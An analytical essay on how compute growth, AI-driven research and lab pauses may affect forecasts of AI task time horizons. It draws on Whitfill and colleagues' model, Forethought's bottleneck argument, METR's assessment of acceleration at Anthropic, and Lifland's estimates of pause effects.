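For the forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They converted dollars to FLOP by assuming that chips would keep getting cheaper at the past rate. On this path, compute grows at about its old pace until roughly 2028 and then slows.

A one-month horizon (167 working hours) at 50% reliability then comes in 2033, instead of 2029 on the unbroken trend. At 80% reliability, it comes seven years later than on the trend. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon starts out shorter, so more of its growth to one month falls after 2028.

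A four-year delay implies a very sharp slowdown. With doublings every seven months from GPT-5's three hours, fewer than two would remain at the beginning of 2028. If those last until 2033, each takes about three years, and compute must be growing only about 1.3-fold a year. Cheaper chips alone could provide roughly that much growth, so the forecast implies that OpenAI's spending on compute almost stops growing.

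OpenAI's plans have grown much larger since then. The headline of The Information's article gave its computing costs as $350 billion, while the July 2026 plan was $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, though the two totals may cover different things. Revenue was also growing faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Early in 2026 it was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold. OpenAI's revenue has since been flat for two months, so the company may not keep to the July plan either.

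Even if OpenAI carries out that plan, its compute would grow only about 2.2-fold a year after 2026. If the old rate was fourfold, the formula gives a doubling of the horizon about every 12 months. The slowdown would be milder than in the published forecast but would begin a year earlier.

### Whether better methods need more compute

Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of their main equation, which rules out AI speeding up research without more hardware. They acknowledge that this is contestable, and in an appendix they add human researchers, giving them about two-thirds of the weight in producing new methods. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

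The result changes more if AI agents do the research. Suppose that effective research labour, human and AI together, grows tenfold a year. With the same constants and fourfold compute growth, the horizon grows 1.55 times as fast as before, which would cut a seven-month doubling time to four and a half months. Halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by only 28%. This calculation assumes that extra labour keeps helping however little compute each researcher has, which is disputed.

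The case for a hard limit is that AI research is experimental, and experiments need chips. Epoch AI expressed it with a formula that economists use for factories. In the version with equal weights,

speed of progress = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute, L is research labour, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is below zero, extra labour alone can raise progress only up to a ceiling. Epoch AI cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4, but noted that nobody had a good estimate for AI research.

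Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the ceiling is probably much higher. The table shows how fast methods would improve, relative to today's pace, if compute stayed fixed.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
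| −1 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, thinks that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. His reasons include:

- Factory estimates come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands.
- They count more workers but not smarter ones. Eight AI researchers guessed, at the median, that progress would be six times as fast if every colleague were as good as the best one.
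- Better methods make experiments cheaper, so a lab can run more of them on the same chips.

A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that better methods don't make more of them possible. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world's chips can run has fallen for ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet methods kept improving. This is a good answer to the claim that large experiments are indispensable, but it doesn't show that small ones would be enough if total compute stopped growing, because total compute grew enormously over the same period.

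Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute grows 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. He calls his note rough and says compute could become a bottleneck much sooner than he expects.

A small public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, provides some evidence for his view. Volunteers compete to train a fixed language model as fast as possible on standard hardware, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. Experiments that use little compute can therefore produce large gains, although nobody has shown how many of these gains would carry over to frontier models.

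METR used the same contest to compare the cost of AI and human research, including compute for experiments. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Agents could spend up to $10,000 per run, and the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. Agents were better value only for small improvements, on budgets of at most $3,300. The test used models from before autumn 2026.

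### Records from inside Anthropic and Google

The best evidence on AI-driven research at a frontier lab comes from METR staff who worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks until late October 2026. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up.

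In the Whitfill model, growth can double only if compute growth doubles or γ rises, so this finding is evidence against the compute-only version. However, experimental compute may have grown faster, and the index doesn't measure time horizons.

The finding also helps narrow the range of ρ. If compute and methods had each supplied half of the earlier progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. That is hard to reconcile with a ceiling of two, the last row of the table. The other rows all allow roughly threefold progress with 10 to 100 times the research labour, so the 2026 record isn't yet enough to distinguish a low ceiling from no ceiling.

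METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though this figure is very uncertain. The estimate of total acceleration also depends on the method. Other reasonable analyses put progress at between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster than it was.

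Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the details behind METR's finding that it saw no significant bottleneck in compute, data or methods for the next 12 months. METR had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident in the result. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agreed with many of the conclusions and said that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

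In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own work, according to Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements, while Kavukcuoglu could have meant something as ordinary as AI-generated training data. But Google released new models between the two statements, so they could both be accurate.

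Anthropic's progress has about doubled in speed, while another lab measured no change. It would therefore be a mistake to apply Anthropic's speedup to the whole industry, or to assume, as the compute-only model does, that no lab can break the link between compute and progress.

### Pauses and waiting periods

In November 2026, Anthropic decided to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, a small slowdown in one kind of compute use. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

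The effect is small because Anthropic's experiments and reinforcement learning continue during the six weeks, and the delayed run can use their results. If all of the company's R&D compute stopped for six weeks, every later date in the compute-only model would slip by about six weeks.

Waiting periods have a larger effect because a lab has to wait before it can use each significantly better model for research on its successors. Lifland's estimates are medians of wide distributions, and the longer period assumes a start in January 2027.

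| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days (proposed for legislation) | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Lifland wants a much longer pause, so low estimates for milder measures support his case. The model behind them is also sensitive to its assumptions about how the time horizon will grow. There is a good argument that growth should eventually be faster than exponential, because an AI that could do any task would have an infinite horizon. But METR points out that changing only the setting for how strongly growth speeds up can move the model's date for an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. The two-to-three-day figure is therefore better read as "very little" than as a measurement.

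### Three scenarios for compute

The table below shows when the 50% horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) and one working year (2,000 hours), starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026. The compute-only columns use the main formula of Whitfill and colleagues, in which the horizon doubles every seven months when compute grows fourfold a year. The AI-research columns use their formula that includes labour, in which effective research labour grows tenfold a year and the doubling time starts at four and a half months.

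| Growth of R&D compute | One month, compute only | One year, compute only | One month, AI research | One year, AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend: fourfold a year throughout | Spring 2028 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| Slowdown: 2.2-fold from January 2028 | +3 months | +22 months | No change | +3 months |
| Bust: 1.5-fold from 2027 to 2029, then 2.2-fold | +29 months | +48 months | +4 months | +14 months |

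The bust row uses the growth rate that would result if buyers halved their chip spending, as telecom companies once halved their own investment. Labs would probably cut research compute first, so growth in research compute could fall further. The result in the slowdown row depends heavily on the starting date. If growth fell to 2.2-fold in January 2027, as OpenAI's plan implies, the delay to the one-month horizon in the compute-only model would be about a year instead of three months.

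The starting horizon is another large source of uncertainty. If the horizon doubles every seven months, starting from the low end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 would make every trend date nine months later, and starting from the high end would make every date 17 months earlier. Either change is larger than the effect of the 2028 slowdown on the one-month date.

A permanent slowdown lengthens every later doubling. On the compute-only trend, the one-month horizon is only half a doubling away when growth slows in 2028, so it is delayed by three months. The one-year horizon is still four doublings away, so it is delayed by nearly two years.

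The earliest dates also come from scenarios in which AI does much of the research, and those depend least on buying more chips. In other scenarios, milestones come later and depend more on compute, so a slowdown widens the gap between the early and late dates. If compute growth stays on trend, the models' dates for the one-year horizon are 18 months apart. A slowdown in 2028 delays the early date by three months and the late one by 22, which widens the gap to about three years.

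A compute slowdown causes the longest delays on tasks that AI does badly today. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve using a computer by sight than on software tasks. Closing that gap takes three to four years if horizons double every seven months, or six to eight if compute growth halves and nothing else speeds up.
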